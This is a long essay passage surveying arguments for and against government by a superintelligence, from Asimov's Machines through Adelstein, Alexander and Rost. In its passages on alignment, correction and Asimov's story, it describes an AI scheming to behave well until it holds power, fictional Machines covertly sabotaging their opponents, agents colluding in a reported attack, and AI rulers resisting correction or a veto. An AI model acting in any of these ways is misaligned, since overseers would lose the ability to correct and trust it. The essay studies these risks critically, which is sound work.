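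Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why delegating to existing institutions works. Parliaments can let a central bank set interest rates because they can follow what it does, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost argues that several safeguards, including accountability and the ability to correct a ruler, depend on this capacity for oversight. They work as separate checks on a central bank, but would weaken together under a far more capable ruler.

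Success in a trial might not persuade people to accept an AI's authority. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) points to social media companies, which gave people new ways to speak and organise but still faced a crisis of trust over who had the right to set the rules. He argues that people need reasons they can understand and a real chance to challenge decisions. The 2025 experiment offers some support, since players preferred the rule the researchers could explain, though they may have liked it for other reasons.

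A better trial would give an AI system binding power over something small, such as a town's parking charges, for a fixed period, and compare the results with those of similar towns. Residents could vote on whether to keep the system. This would show how real people behave under an AI's decisions and whether they accept them. However, it would only test a system that the town could understand and switch off.

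## The case for government by a superintelligence

Since the early days of computers, writers have imagined machines that govern better than people. The arguments for such machines would justify giving them very different amounts of power. One would justify a system that only prevents a few kinds of catastrophe, while another would justify putting a machine in charge of almost every important decision.

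### Early proposals, 1950 to 2014

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines plan the economies of the world's four regions. People still hold every political office and can ignore the Machines' advice, but the Machines expect this and adjust their advice to allow for it. When small faults appear, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal, the head of the world government consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin. She concludes that the Machines are causing the faults on purpose so that their opponents lose jobs and influence, and she approves. The Machines must protect humanity, and they have calculated that it would suffer without them.

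In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, proposed that a superintelligence should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the system should recognise that Fred really wants box B. It would act only where people's improved wishes agreed, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for those wishes to block an action than to cause one. He meant the process as a starting point that could replace itself, not as a plan for a permanent government.

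Bostrom's 2006 paper on the singleton left open whether the highest authority would be a machine. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a "sovereign", an AI system with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals. He contrasted it with an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out one command and waits for the next. During a famine, an oracle could explain how to get food to people, and a genie could deliver it when someone asked. A sovereign with the goal of ending hunger would act without waiting for a request, and might go on to change how the world farms and trades. Bostrom considered Yudkowsky's idea of improved human wishes as one possible goal for a sovereign.

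In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited system, which he called an "AI Nanny". The nanny would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, but it would control a worldwide surveillance network and many robots. It would stop people from developing dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, until they understood them better. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its own goals or doing things that most people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI, so government by AI might continue after the nanny's rule ended.

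### Dangers that may require a faster authority

The claim that the world needs such a system rests on an argument like this:

1. Some dangers will destroy civilisation unless someone stops them quickly and reliably.
2. Human institutions are too slow or too unreliable to stop all of them.
3. An aligned superintelligence with enough power could stop them.
4. Nothing else could.
5. So, if civilisation is to survive, a superintelligence must have enough power to stop them.

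Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports the first two premises. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), adds the argument that some threats may require decisions faster than any human could make them. Suppose a malicious program starts on one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every hour. If officials take a day to agree on a response, the program will be on about 17 million computers by then, compared with at most two if an automatic defence acts within an hour.

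The defence system in this example has to act quickly, but it doesn't need the power to govern. A parliament could pass a law in advance that lets it disconnect infected computers and do nothing else. Instructions written in advance work less well for dangers that nobody foresaw. An instruction to stop anything that could kill a billion people would leave the system to judge which experiments, weapons programmes and companies are too dangerous. Vaguer instructions leave more to the system's judgement, which makes it more like Bostrom's sovereign.

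Even a system with a vague order would not need authority over pensions or schools. But it might need powers of surveillance and force, which it could also use for other purposes.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because people have proposed several alternatives. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues for many competing AI systems, with people using some to check others. *Being Against Handoverism* discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan to keep people in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. This would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

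*Being Against Handoverism* objects that such alternatives are either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. Instability is a serious problem for Barak's plan, since a single developer that broke the limit could upset the balance. It is less clearly fatal to Naam's plan. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that one AI model could pose a material risk of extinction by itself. He and Bostrom therefore disagree largely about whether a single attacker could overwhelm many well-equipped defenders, which may depend on technologies not yet invented.

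If no defence of that kind is possible and people build superintelligence anyway, the argument does establish a need, but only for reliable enforcement against a short list of dangers. Adelstein also expects humans to lose control of most important decisions in the long run, because competition will favour those who let AI decide. This forecast doesn't support the claim that the world needs a superintelligence to govern it.

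### Whether the better decision-maker should decide

A second argument does not depend on an emergency:

1. Whoever would make the best decisions on a matter should make them.
2. A superintelligence would make better decisions than people on nearly all important matters.
3. So a superintelligence should make those decisions.

Many people reject the first premise because they think a ruler also needs consent. The second premise faces difficulties even if they are wrong.

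In *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, Bartlett (2016) defends government by AI by listing human limits. He notes that most people can recall only five to nine unrelated items immediately after hearing them, yet leaders must deal with about 196 countries whose economies, religions and politics affect one another. Every generation also has to relearn the same things. When a driver dies because she did not check for a car coming the wrong way, almost no other drivers learn from it, whereas a network of self-driving cars could pass the lesson to every car at once.

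The memory limit matters less than Bartlett suggests, because no president runs a country from memory. Officials divide the work, keep records and use computers. The useful comparison is between a superintelligence that governs and a human government advised by one. Instant sharing also has a drawback, since a network that learns the wrong lesson would pass it to every car.

Bartlett's psychological evidence is more relevant to this comparison. He argues that people are prone to group loyalty and emotional reactions, and that many enjoy political conflict for its own sake. An official with those traits might ignore even excellent advice. But Bartlett also accepts that people who recognised their limits might learn to govern themselves well without depending so heavily on machines. If his argument succeeds, it shows that AI government would be better than what people have now, but it leaves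 open whether the world needs it.

Adelstein relies more on character. He argues that evolution did not design people to be good, whereas developers can build AI systems with moral aims from the start, so there is less of a limit on how honest or compassionate those systems could become. He suspects he would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. He bases this partly on the reasonable answers current models give to high-stakes questions. But good answers are limited evidence of good conduct. In the Hugging Face attack, agents recognised that their actions were unethical and took them anyway.

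Virtue matters so much to Adelstein because he thinks the future could be extremely good but that most paths would miss nearly all of the possible value. He describes an optimal world that follows the correct moral values, a compromise world that follows a fair settlement among reasonable values, and an unguided world that follows no particular values. He guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the optimal world's value, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the compromise world's. If a handover goes well, he expects the optimal world if objective moral truths exist and the compromise world if they don't. He expects the unguided world if people keep control.

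These guesses make even a risky handover look attractive, but only if failure is not too bad. Set the optimal world's value at 100 and the unguided world's at 1, and let p be the chance that a handover leads to the optimal world. If a failed handover produces a world worth nothing, handing over is the better bet whenever p exceeds 1%. If failure produces a world as bad as the optimal one is good, handing over is better only when

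100p − 100(1 − p) > 1

which requires p to exceed 50.5%. Adelstein does not recommend gambling at low odds, since he wants strong evidence before any handover.

A well-meaning AI could cause a failure of the worse kind by accepting the wrong moral theory. Adelstein discusses two views about how many people there should be. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Under critical-level theories, a life counts as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose an AI must choose between ten billion people with a welfare of 1 each and one billion people with a welfare of 8 each. Under totalism, the larger population is better, by 10 billion units to 8 billion. With a threshold of 5, each person in the larger population counts for −4 and each in the smaller for 3, so the totals are −40 billion and 3 billion. If the critical-level theory is correct, an AI that acted on totalism would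 create a world worse than one with nobody in it.

The obvious compromise is to take a superintelligence's advice and let people decide. Adelstein compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works if all mistakes are about equally harmful, but a veto can be valuable when some mistakes are much worse. Suppose an AI makes 95 good decisions and 5 bad ones, and people with a veto block 10 of the good decisions and 3 of the bad ones. If blocking a good decision does 1 unit of harm, the veto is worth having as long as a bad decision would do more than about 3.3 units. In an emergency, however, a veto could do great harm by leaving the danger in place.

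Adelstein also doubts that people would act on unwelcome moral advice. If an AI advised them to take wild animal suffering seriously, he thinks most would ignore it, just as many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. If the AI is right about the animals, this is a weakness of human control.

The essayist Scott Alexander applies the competence argument to government in an October 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The kind of handover he finds plausible would serve human interests, and he distinguishes it from "successionism", the view that AI systems should replace humans as rulers of the Earth at humanity's expense. He argues that, on a liberal view, the state is a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. In his view, people who would let safer and cleaner robots collect their rubbish should also accept robot legislators that do better than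 human ones.

The comparison works best for tasks on which people already agree about what counts as success. Neighbours can easily agree on whether the rubbish has gone, for example. Many of the most important political decisions lack that agreement. People may never agree on whether a law that raised taxes to pay for hospitals was an improvement, and legislatures exist partly to settle such disagreements.

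### Protection from the people who command AI

Alexander's other argument starts from the danger of coups that Davidson and colleagues describe:

1. AI will probably replace most of the workers and soldiers whose refusal can now stop a tyrant.
2. Whoever commands the AI soldiers could then seize power, perhaps permanently.
3. Only soldiers that refuse undemocratic orders from anyone can prevent this.
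4. So AI soldiers must be loyal to democracy itself, above any commander.

Alexander considers requiring the president, the Speaker of the House and the heads of the armed forces to all approve each military order, but they could still agree to share power among themselves. He can imagine a system in which 51% of voters approve each order with private digital keys, but doubts that anyone would set it up.

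He adds that the defenders of freedom have to win every time, because a dictator needs only one victory. As with nuclear war, a small yearly risk that never falls makes disaster likely eventually. AI soldiers would likewise have to stay loyal indefinitely. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the chance of never suffering a takeover is about 98%.

The argument makes a fairly good case that military AI should refuse some orders. *Rapid fire governance* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with soldiers and federal employees, who already have a duty to reject unconstitutional orders. It would also let Congress quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing power if the executive broke the constitution. Like *Rapid fire governance*, *liberty by design up to speed version* doesn't require a machine that makes policy. It would keep people in charge and have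 AI help legislators and judges oversee how government and industry use AI.

But AI soldiers that can refuse orders can end up choosing who governs. If two candidates both claim to have won an election, the soldiers must obey one of them or neither. Developers could train them to follow the courts in such cases, but corrupt judges could exploit this, so the soldiers would need some judgement about when to stop obeying the courts. Alexander accepts that even this arrangement is a form of handover, because the government would ultimately depend on what its AI soldiers valued.

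### Alexander's five proposals

Alexander calls that arrangement "Kemalist AI" and treats it as the weakest of five possible handovers. The name recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and forced out four civilian governments between 1960 and 1997. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the other four as President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The table's right-hand column gives the argument that would best justify each proposal.

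| Proposal | What AI would do | What people would keep | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Serve as soldiers loyal to democracy | Every political office | Protection |
| President Claude | Hold the presidency if voters elect it | The vote and other offices | Competence |
| Parliament of Angels | Vote on laws as each citizen's representative | The right to overrule their own representative | Competence |
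| Night Watchman | Prevent violence, theft and fraud, if the name has its usual meaning in political philosophy | Most other decisions | Necessity |
| God | Arrange the world as it sees fit | Whatever the AI leaves to them | Competence |

"President Claude" begins with a constitutional amendment that lets an AI stand for office. Alexander imagines the 2028 election with four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned "Claude 10", which cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and has views closer to the voter's than any rival's. He asks whether the voter would choose someone else. He also worries that loyal AI soldiers would do little good if corrupt politicians could win elections with AI-written propaganda. His example makes a strong case for this imaginary candidate, but real voters would have to judge an AI's honesty from its public behaviour, as they do with politicians.

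The Parliament of Angels is meant to combine the strengths of direct and representative democracy. Voters lack time to study every law, and Alexander complains that interest groups in California exploit this by hiding provisions that benefit them in attractive ballot proposals. Each citizen would train an AI on their political views, perhaps by writing essays or by naming a favourite commentator and listing a few points of disagreement. The AI would vote as the citizen would if they were smarter, better informed and willing to negotiate for thousands of hours. Citizens could overrule it on any issue.

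In effect, this applies Yudkowsky's method to one voter at a time, and it would be hard to check for the same reason. When a representative's vote surprises its citizen, the citizen can't easily tell whether it saw something they missed or misunderstood them. Faults shared by many representatives would be especially dangerous. Suppose 49% of citizens would support a law after careful thought and 51% would oppose it. If the underlying model wrongly records 4% of the opponents as supporters, the law passes with about 51% of the vote.

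Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads Alexander as favouring the last proposal. She quotes him as suggesting that people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned could tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo, who opposes handover, asks how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent enough. The protection argument shows why nobody should command an army that obeys every order, but an army that refused some orders would meet that concern without a handover.

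### Six conditions for a handover

Adelstein would have people hand over most critical decisions only when AI systems meet six conditions:

- Alignment: strong evidence shows that they have no hidden aims.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find moral truths and are better at philosophy than the best humans.
- No lock-in: they are willing to change their values when they find new evidence.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
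- Intelligence: their ability matches the decisions people give them, and is immensely superior before they take over most decisions.
- Testing: they have made good low-stakes decisions, for example in running a company, and have then advised people on high-stakes ones.

Adelstein acknowledges that current AI systems fail the test of coherence. After the incidents of 2026, it would also be hard to argue that they meet the condition on alignment. All the arguments for AI government depend on alignment, but Alexander stipulates perfect alignment in his examples, and Bartlett hardly discusses what goals a governing AI would have. If a governing AI were misaligned, its intelligence and speed would make it more dangerous, and it could use the power that lets it prevent catastrophes to cause them.

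Good behaviour may not be enough to show that an AI is aligned. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that an AI is scheming, meaning that it will behave well only until it has power. If an aligned AI would pass every test, and a scheming one would recognise most tests and have a 90% chance of passing them all, a perfect record lowers the chance of scheming only to about 18%. Adelstein would also accept evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which might reveal its motives more directly.

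He is optimistic that people will learn fairly soon after building advanced AI whether they have solved alignment, partly because he thinks a misaligned superintelligence would kill or disempower everyone, so survival would be evidence of alignment. But a patient system might wait to be handed power, since that would be safer than fighting for it, in which case survival before the handover would prove little.

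To stop one company or government from building a ruler that serves its own interests, Adelstein suggests either an international project or a rule that leading AI systems from several developers must agree on a plan. Investigators would check whether the systems had colluded, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

A handover might also come gradually, through political rights for digital minds (conscious AI systems, if they are possible). If 80 billion digital minds and 8 billion people each had a vote, people would have about 9% of the votes. Adelstein considers this one of the more promising routes and sees it as an extension of liberal principles. It depends on which AI systems are conscious. It also needs a rule about copying, because otherwise anyone who could make a million copies of a loyal system would gain a million votes. The argument for this route is that digital minds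 would deserve political rights, so it would apply even if they governed no better than people do.

Adelstein expects gradual change to involve some clear decisions, such as whether to give AI systems control of the legal system. People could check at those points whether the six conditions are met. He also suggests a deal in which humans control the solar system while AI systems decide how to use most of the rest of the universe.

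### Telling reflection from drift

The conditions on coherence and lock-in are in tension. An AI could never correct a moral mistake if its values were perfectly fixed, but it could end up pursuing almost anything if they changed easily. Adelstein proposes that values should change only for good reasons, which requires someone to recognise which reasons are good.

Suppose an AI that manages farming at first prioritizes food prices and farmers' incomes. A year later, it gives great weight to the suffering of insects and favors banning most pesticides. It might have found a sound moral argument, or it might have drifted, as the trading agents did when earlier mistakes in their own records influenced their later decisions. Its overseers would see the same change in policy in either case, and a capable AI could explain it persuasively.

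Experiments could help show whether good reasoning or irrelevant pressure changed the AI's mind. Overseers could give the argument about insects to fresh copies of the AI that had not spent a year managing farms. If the copies also changed their minds, that year would be a less likely cause. The overseers could then reword the argument or insert a flaw. An AI that responded to good reasoning should accept the reworded version and reject the flawed one. These tests would detect drift caused by irrelevant pressure, but they could not show that the AI's starting values or standards of argument were right.

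In an interview summarised by Forethought, Adelstein and the host, Fin Moorhouse, discussed training AI systems with different principles for forming beliefs, then looking for conclusions they share. Agreement is stronger evidence if the systems make independent mistakes. Suppose each has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly, and their errors are independent. If three systems all give the same answer, it is about 77% likely to be right. With ten systems, the figure is about 98%. But if all ten make the same mistakes because they learned from the same human writing, their shared answer is still only 60% likely to be right.

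Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could evaluate and improve their own philosophy as reliably as the plan requires. The two also discussed whether people could recognise philosophy beyond their level. Adelstein suggests in the essay that professional philosophers could be surveyed, but they might mark down correct conclusions that seemed strange. In a society that accepted slavery, a panel of respected thinkers could have concluded that an AI condemning it had drifted. Training an AI to satisfy such a panel would lock in the panel's mistakes. A similar danger came up in the interview, that selecting against "weird" moral conclusions could lock in something mediocre.

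Developers already face a version of this choice. Adelstein approvingly quotes the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. If there is a true, universal ethics, Anthropic hopes Claude will follow it. If not, Claude should follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways that people endorsed, a standard close to Yudkowsky's. If neither exists, Claude should follow the document's own ideals, as people committed to them would refine them. The passage describes what Claude should aim for, but an overseer would still need a way to tell whether a surprising conclusion had brought Claude closer to it.

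Adelstein expects people to resist an AI's moral recommendations most when they are most radical. People would therefore be most likely to reject its advice both when it had corrected a serious human error and when its values had gone badly wrong. If power were handed over early, he would keep a legal process, comparable to a constitutional convention, through which people could take it back. The AI would have to keep respecting that process even if it concluded on reflection that people would use it badly.

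## The case against government by a superintelligence

The usual argument for government by a superintelligence assumes that it would be wise, fast and well meaning. Critics can accept this and still object, asking what would give it the right to rule, whether people could be free under it, how much it could know about their lives, and who could undo its mistakes.

### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

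Some familiar arguments for democracy may not work against a superintelligence. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of human guardians has ever shown the knowledge and virtue to rule everyone else. Hélène Landemore argues that large, varied groups can reach better decisions than individual experts. A superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl's guardians lacked, and it might make better decisions than even a large and varied group. The case against government by a superintelligence therefore needs an argument that holds even if it would decide better than people do.

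In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replies to anyone who claims power because they know more: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to search his house for cigarettes. The competence argument for AI government relies on the same step, that whoever would make the best decisions should make them.

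Alexander suspects that much of the resistance to AI rulers comes from wanting a leader of one's own kind. In *Against Against Handover* he points out that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 cannot have cared much whether the president looked like them. They presumably wanted competence and good character, and his imaginary candidate, Claude 10, has more of both than its rivals. This is a good reply to voters who would reject an AI for being made of silicon, but Estlund's objection is about who authorised the ruler. Claude 10 would meet that objection by winning an election, but a system installed by a company or an army would not. Even an election might not be enough if it were the last one, because the voters would be choosing for future generations, who could never vote the system out.

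Consent can also come too late. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process for something as transformative as AI would start with whether to build it at all. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help update the principles that guide Claude. They did not ask whether such systems should exist, and Anthropic could use the answers as it liked.

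*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) examines the power that search engines, social networks and similar systems already have over how people deal with one another. Lazar thinks such power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. A court that convicts a guilty man without a trial serves a justified end by the wrong procedure. A vigilante who gives him a fair hearing follows a better procedure but has no authority to try him. At best, the competence argument shows that a superintelligence would serve justified ends, which leaves open whether it would follow legitimate procedures or have the authority to govern.

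### Reasons that people can follow

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could accept, and if its justifications are open to all of them. Rost argues that a superintelligence could fail this test in two ways. Its reasoning might be opaque, meaning that people lack the tools to see it, which better interpretability research could fix. Or it might be incomprehensible, so that no human could follow it even with full access. A 200-page court judgment is hard to read, but a patient reader can understand it because judges think much like other people. Rost expects a superintelligent ruler's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because a ruler that used only reasoning people could follow would lose the advantage that made it worth having.

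That last step doesn't always hold, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. An AI might likewise discover a tax reform that nobody had thought of and explain it in two pages. Rost's objection holds where checking is as hard as finding, for example if the AI closed a city's main industry to prevent a war 40 years later.

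When nobody can explain every decision, Abiri suggests giving the public, in place of full explanations, stable principles for what a system will and will not do, short letters in plain language when a decision has serious consequences, and a predictable way to have decisions reviewed. These would help with present systems, but review would be less useful under a superintelligence because the reviewers might not understand the decision either.

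Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom DeepMind named its mediation system, held that legitimate law must come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. A superintelligence that issued laws would skip that discussion, even if it explained them perfectly. It could avoid this objection by drafting proposals for people to debate and pass, but then people would be governing.

### Judging a ruler by its results

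Rost considers Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority the most promising defence. On this view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by using their own judgement. A hiker who wants to get home alive, for example, has reason to obey an avalanche warning. She needs to know that the forecasts are usually right, but she doesn't need to understand the forecaster's reasoning. A superintelligence could therefore be legitimate even if nobody understood it.

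People would still have to know that its record was good. They can check an AI's flood forecast by seeing whether the river rises, but if the AI orders a dam and no flood comes, they cannot easily tell whether they needed the dam. People manage to assess central banks and public health agencies, which also change the events they are judged by. But Rost thinks this gets much harder as the gap in ability grows, partly because a very capable ruler could influence the measures of its own success. For instance, an AI judged by the unemployment rate might create pointless jobs. Overseers could look for a better measure, but the AI might be the only one able to tell which measures were better.

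Raz also made an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A matchmaking program might choose better spouses than people do, but few people would let it order them to marry. If a society's direction is a matter of this kind, a superintelligence would have no right to set it, even with a perfect record.

### Freedom under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody holds uncontrolled power to interfere with them, a condition he calls non-domination. A slave whose master never beats him or gives him an unwelcome order is still not free, because his comfort depends on the master's goodwill. He also has good reason to flatter the master and keep his complaints to himself. Everyone would be in a similar position under a superintelligence that nobody could stop, however kind it was.

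Pettit accepts that a state can tax and imprison people without dominating them if its citizens share equal control over it. Rost's example is the European Commission, which is unelected but has to deal with national governments, the European Parliament and the courts. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix argue that Europeans still have too little real political contest over what it does. If a superintelligence governed instead, national experts could not assess its proposals and judges could not tell whether it had exceeded its powers. The usual remedies for a dominating institution, replacing its officials or narrowing its remit, would not help because the gap in ability would remain.

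Defenders could reply that people already dominate one another. Pettit recognises domination by employers and husbands as well as by states, and a superintelligence might protect people from all of them. That would be a large gain for anyone living under a dictator. But the protection would last only as long as the superintelligence chose to give it, so in Pettit's terms it would still dominate people, even if it treated them well.

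Another reply is that an AI with fixed values isn't much like a master, whose mood can change. If the AI cannot choose to be cruel, its power resembles that of a law. This is convincing for a simple machine, since nobody feels dominated by a lock that opens for anyone with the key. But a system with a broad mandate would have to decide what its values required in situations its designers never considered, which makes the reply less convincing.

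In an essay for Forethought, Adelstein responds to a related worry, that a handover would effectively disenfranchise humans. He argues that a future without one would probably disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously, because digital minds might have no rights at all. If such minds can exist and suffer, this is a strong reason to give them rights, but a weaker reason to put a superintelligence above everyone, because a ruler no one controls would dominate digital minds as well as people.

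### What a central ruler cannot know

Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that an economy depends on facts scattered among millions of people, and that many of these facts are local and short-lived. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users buy less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. To replace prices, a planner would have to gather all these facts and keep them up to date.

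In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott describes how rulers go wrong when they simplify what they govern. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, but the next did much worse, partly because clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had damaged the soil. Villagers also lost firewood, grazing and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the foresters' accounts.

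Scott thought the worst disasters combined four conditions: a state that reorganises nature and society to make them easier to administer, great confidence in rational planning, the power to impose the plan, and a society too weak to resist. Rost judges that a superintelligent authority would meet at least two.

The economist Oskar Lange gave the classic reply to Hayek in 1967, suggesting that a computer could solve in less than a second the equations that markets solve slowly. A superintelligence would certainly do this calculation better. With enough sensors and conversations, it could also collect much of the scattered knowledge, and it would probably have noticed what was happening to the forest soil.

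But people sometimes have reasons to mislead a planner. A farmer who can get water just by asking may ask for more than he needs, but he will be more careful if he has to pay for it. The world would also be more complicated than Lange imagined, because firms and citizens would have powerful AI systems too, and some would use them to outwit the planner.

Some of what a ruler needs to know may not exist until people act. Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which the computer Multivac interviews one voter a year and then decides who should run the country. In their view, Multivac would have no settled public will to read. Even if it could predict a campaign's outcome perfectly, people would lose the campaign and, with it, the chance to question one another and perhaps change what they want.

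But a superintelligent ruler would not have to plan everything. It could leave prices, firms and town councils in place, and Hayek himself wanted a government that enforced general rules. The knowledge objection is therefore serious for the most ambitious of Alexander's five proposals, in which an AI arranges the whole world, but has little force against a system that only prevents violence and theft.

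### Why a powerful ruler must choose to accept correction

Mistakes matter less if people can correct the ruler that makes them. Rost considers three ways to make a superintelligence accept correction and sees a difficulty in each. The AI might value being corrected, but ensuring that it does is part of the alignment problem. Engineers might build limits that no intelligence could get around, but nobody has demonstrated such limits for a superintelligence. Or the AI might be too weak to resist, but then it isn't the superintelligence that the argument for AI government requires.

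He also leaves open the possibility that an AI would reason its way to accepting correction, perhaps because it governs better when people trust it. A simple model, adapted from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows how far such reasoning might go. Suppose an AI wants exactly what people want. It has a plan that will do 10 units of good if the plan is right and 10 units of harm if it is wrong, and the chance that it is right is p. If the AI acts at once, the expected result is

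10p − 10(1 − p)

If it lets people decide instead, and they make the wrong choice with probability e, the expected result is

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

The second figure is higher whenever

e < 1 − p

An AI does better by accepting a veto only if people are less likely to be wrong than it is. An AI that is 60% sure of its plan should accept a veto from people who choose wrongly up to 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should accept it only if they choose wrongly less than 1% of the time. So the more an AI trusts its own judgment, the less reason it has to obey. An AI with the wrong goals might be just as confident, and its belief that people were mistaken would not justify letting it go ahead. People would therefore need a ruler that accepts correction even when it expects the correction to be a mistake.

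Some humans have given up power in this way. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus was appointed, dealt with a military crisis within 16 days and resigned. Rost points out that Cincinnatus was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among them and would have faced consequences if he had stayed in office. Emergency powers have tended to grow where such pressures were weaker, and they might barely constrain a superintelligence.

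If people cannot correct a ruler, its errors can lead to value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it. Human regimes rarely last long enough for this, partly because rulers die and their successors disagree with them. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of surviving for a century. An AI that could copy its goals exactly might cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, giving it a 99% chance of surviving for a century and a 90% chance of surviving for a thousand years. Its values would not have to be unusually bad to do great harm, since a ruler that permanently enforced the respectable opinions of 1700 would have kept slavery.

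Alexander concedes that relying on AI soldiers would be "just more final" than relying on human ones. For critics, that finality is the main problem. The best reply is that a ruler could be designed to keep revising its values, as Yudkowsky and Adelstein propose, though one that revised them badly would be no easier to stop. The lock-in objection applies to any power that nobody can remove, and defenders can fairly say that a human dictator with obedient AI soldiers might last as long as a superintelligence.

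### Rost's six requirements

In April 2026 Rost combined most of these objections into one framework and applied it to a modest hypothetical proposal. A superintelligence would have a limited job above national and local governments, such as monitoring threats to human survival or checking compliance with treaties. A constitution would limit its powers, and other governments would keep all the powers they had not given it. People could suspend, replace or dissolve it, and would have to renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes minimal alignment, meaning the system at least tries to do its job. If even this arrangement fails, proposals that give an AI more power are harder to defend.

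He sets six requirements, treats each as necessary, and first looks at how a human institution handles each one. In the table, "structural" failures are those that would persist however people built the system, and "contingent" failures are those that better technology might remove.

| Requirement | Human comparison | What goes wrong under a superintelligence | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
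| Legitimacy | Risk scores in sentencing | People cannot assess its reasons | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its explanations or rely on penalties | Contingent |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators and emergency powers | It has to accept limits that it could overcome | Contingent, but disputed |
| Non-domination | European Commission | The gap in ability gives it uncontrolled power | Structural, needs new theory |
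| Subsidiarity (keeping powers at the lowest level that can use them well) | European Union's "yellow card" | Its mandate keeps growing | Structural, better design may help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural, better design may help |

The system's mandate could grow in three ways. Legislators who saw the system doing well might vote to give it more to do. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers, and people might approve afterwards because its actions had worked. And because problems overlap, a mandate to prevent pandemics could spread to farming, travel and housing. Rost would counter these pressures with constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules set in advance, and independent judges to decide where the mandate ends.

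Even if each extension of a superintelligence's powers were democratic, together they could leave little for people to decide. If legislators handed over 5% of their remaining powers every year and never took any back, they would have 36% left after 20 years and 8% after 50.

The European Union's experience shows how weak a formal limit can be. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposed European law on the grounds that the matter should be left to individual countries. If the objections reach a third of the votes, known as a "yellow card", the Commission must reconsider the proposal, but it may keep it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to take collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because national governments did not support it.

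A single system at the top would also be a single point of failure, and reforms after a disaster may not go far enough. Governments added financial regulations after the 2008 crash, but Rost cites research that found more continuity than change, partly because the interests behind the old system helped shape the new one. He concludes that people should design for resilience before a failure.

Rost's most original claim is that checks which normally fail separately would fail together under a superintelligence. A central bank that keeps its reasoning secret may still have to answer legislators' questions, and the government can still replace its head. Suppose three such checks each independently catch 70% of serious abuses, so that together they catch 97%. If secrecy cuts one of them to 10%, the three still catch 92%. But if overseers can no longer judge what the institution is doing and every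 check falls to 10%, together they catch only 27%. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all fail because of this inability to judge.

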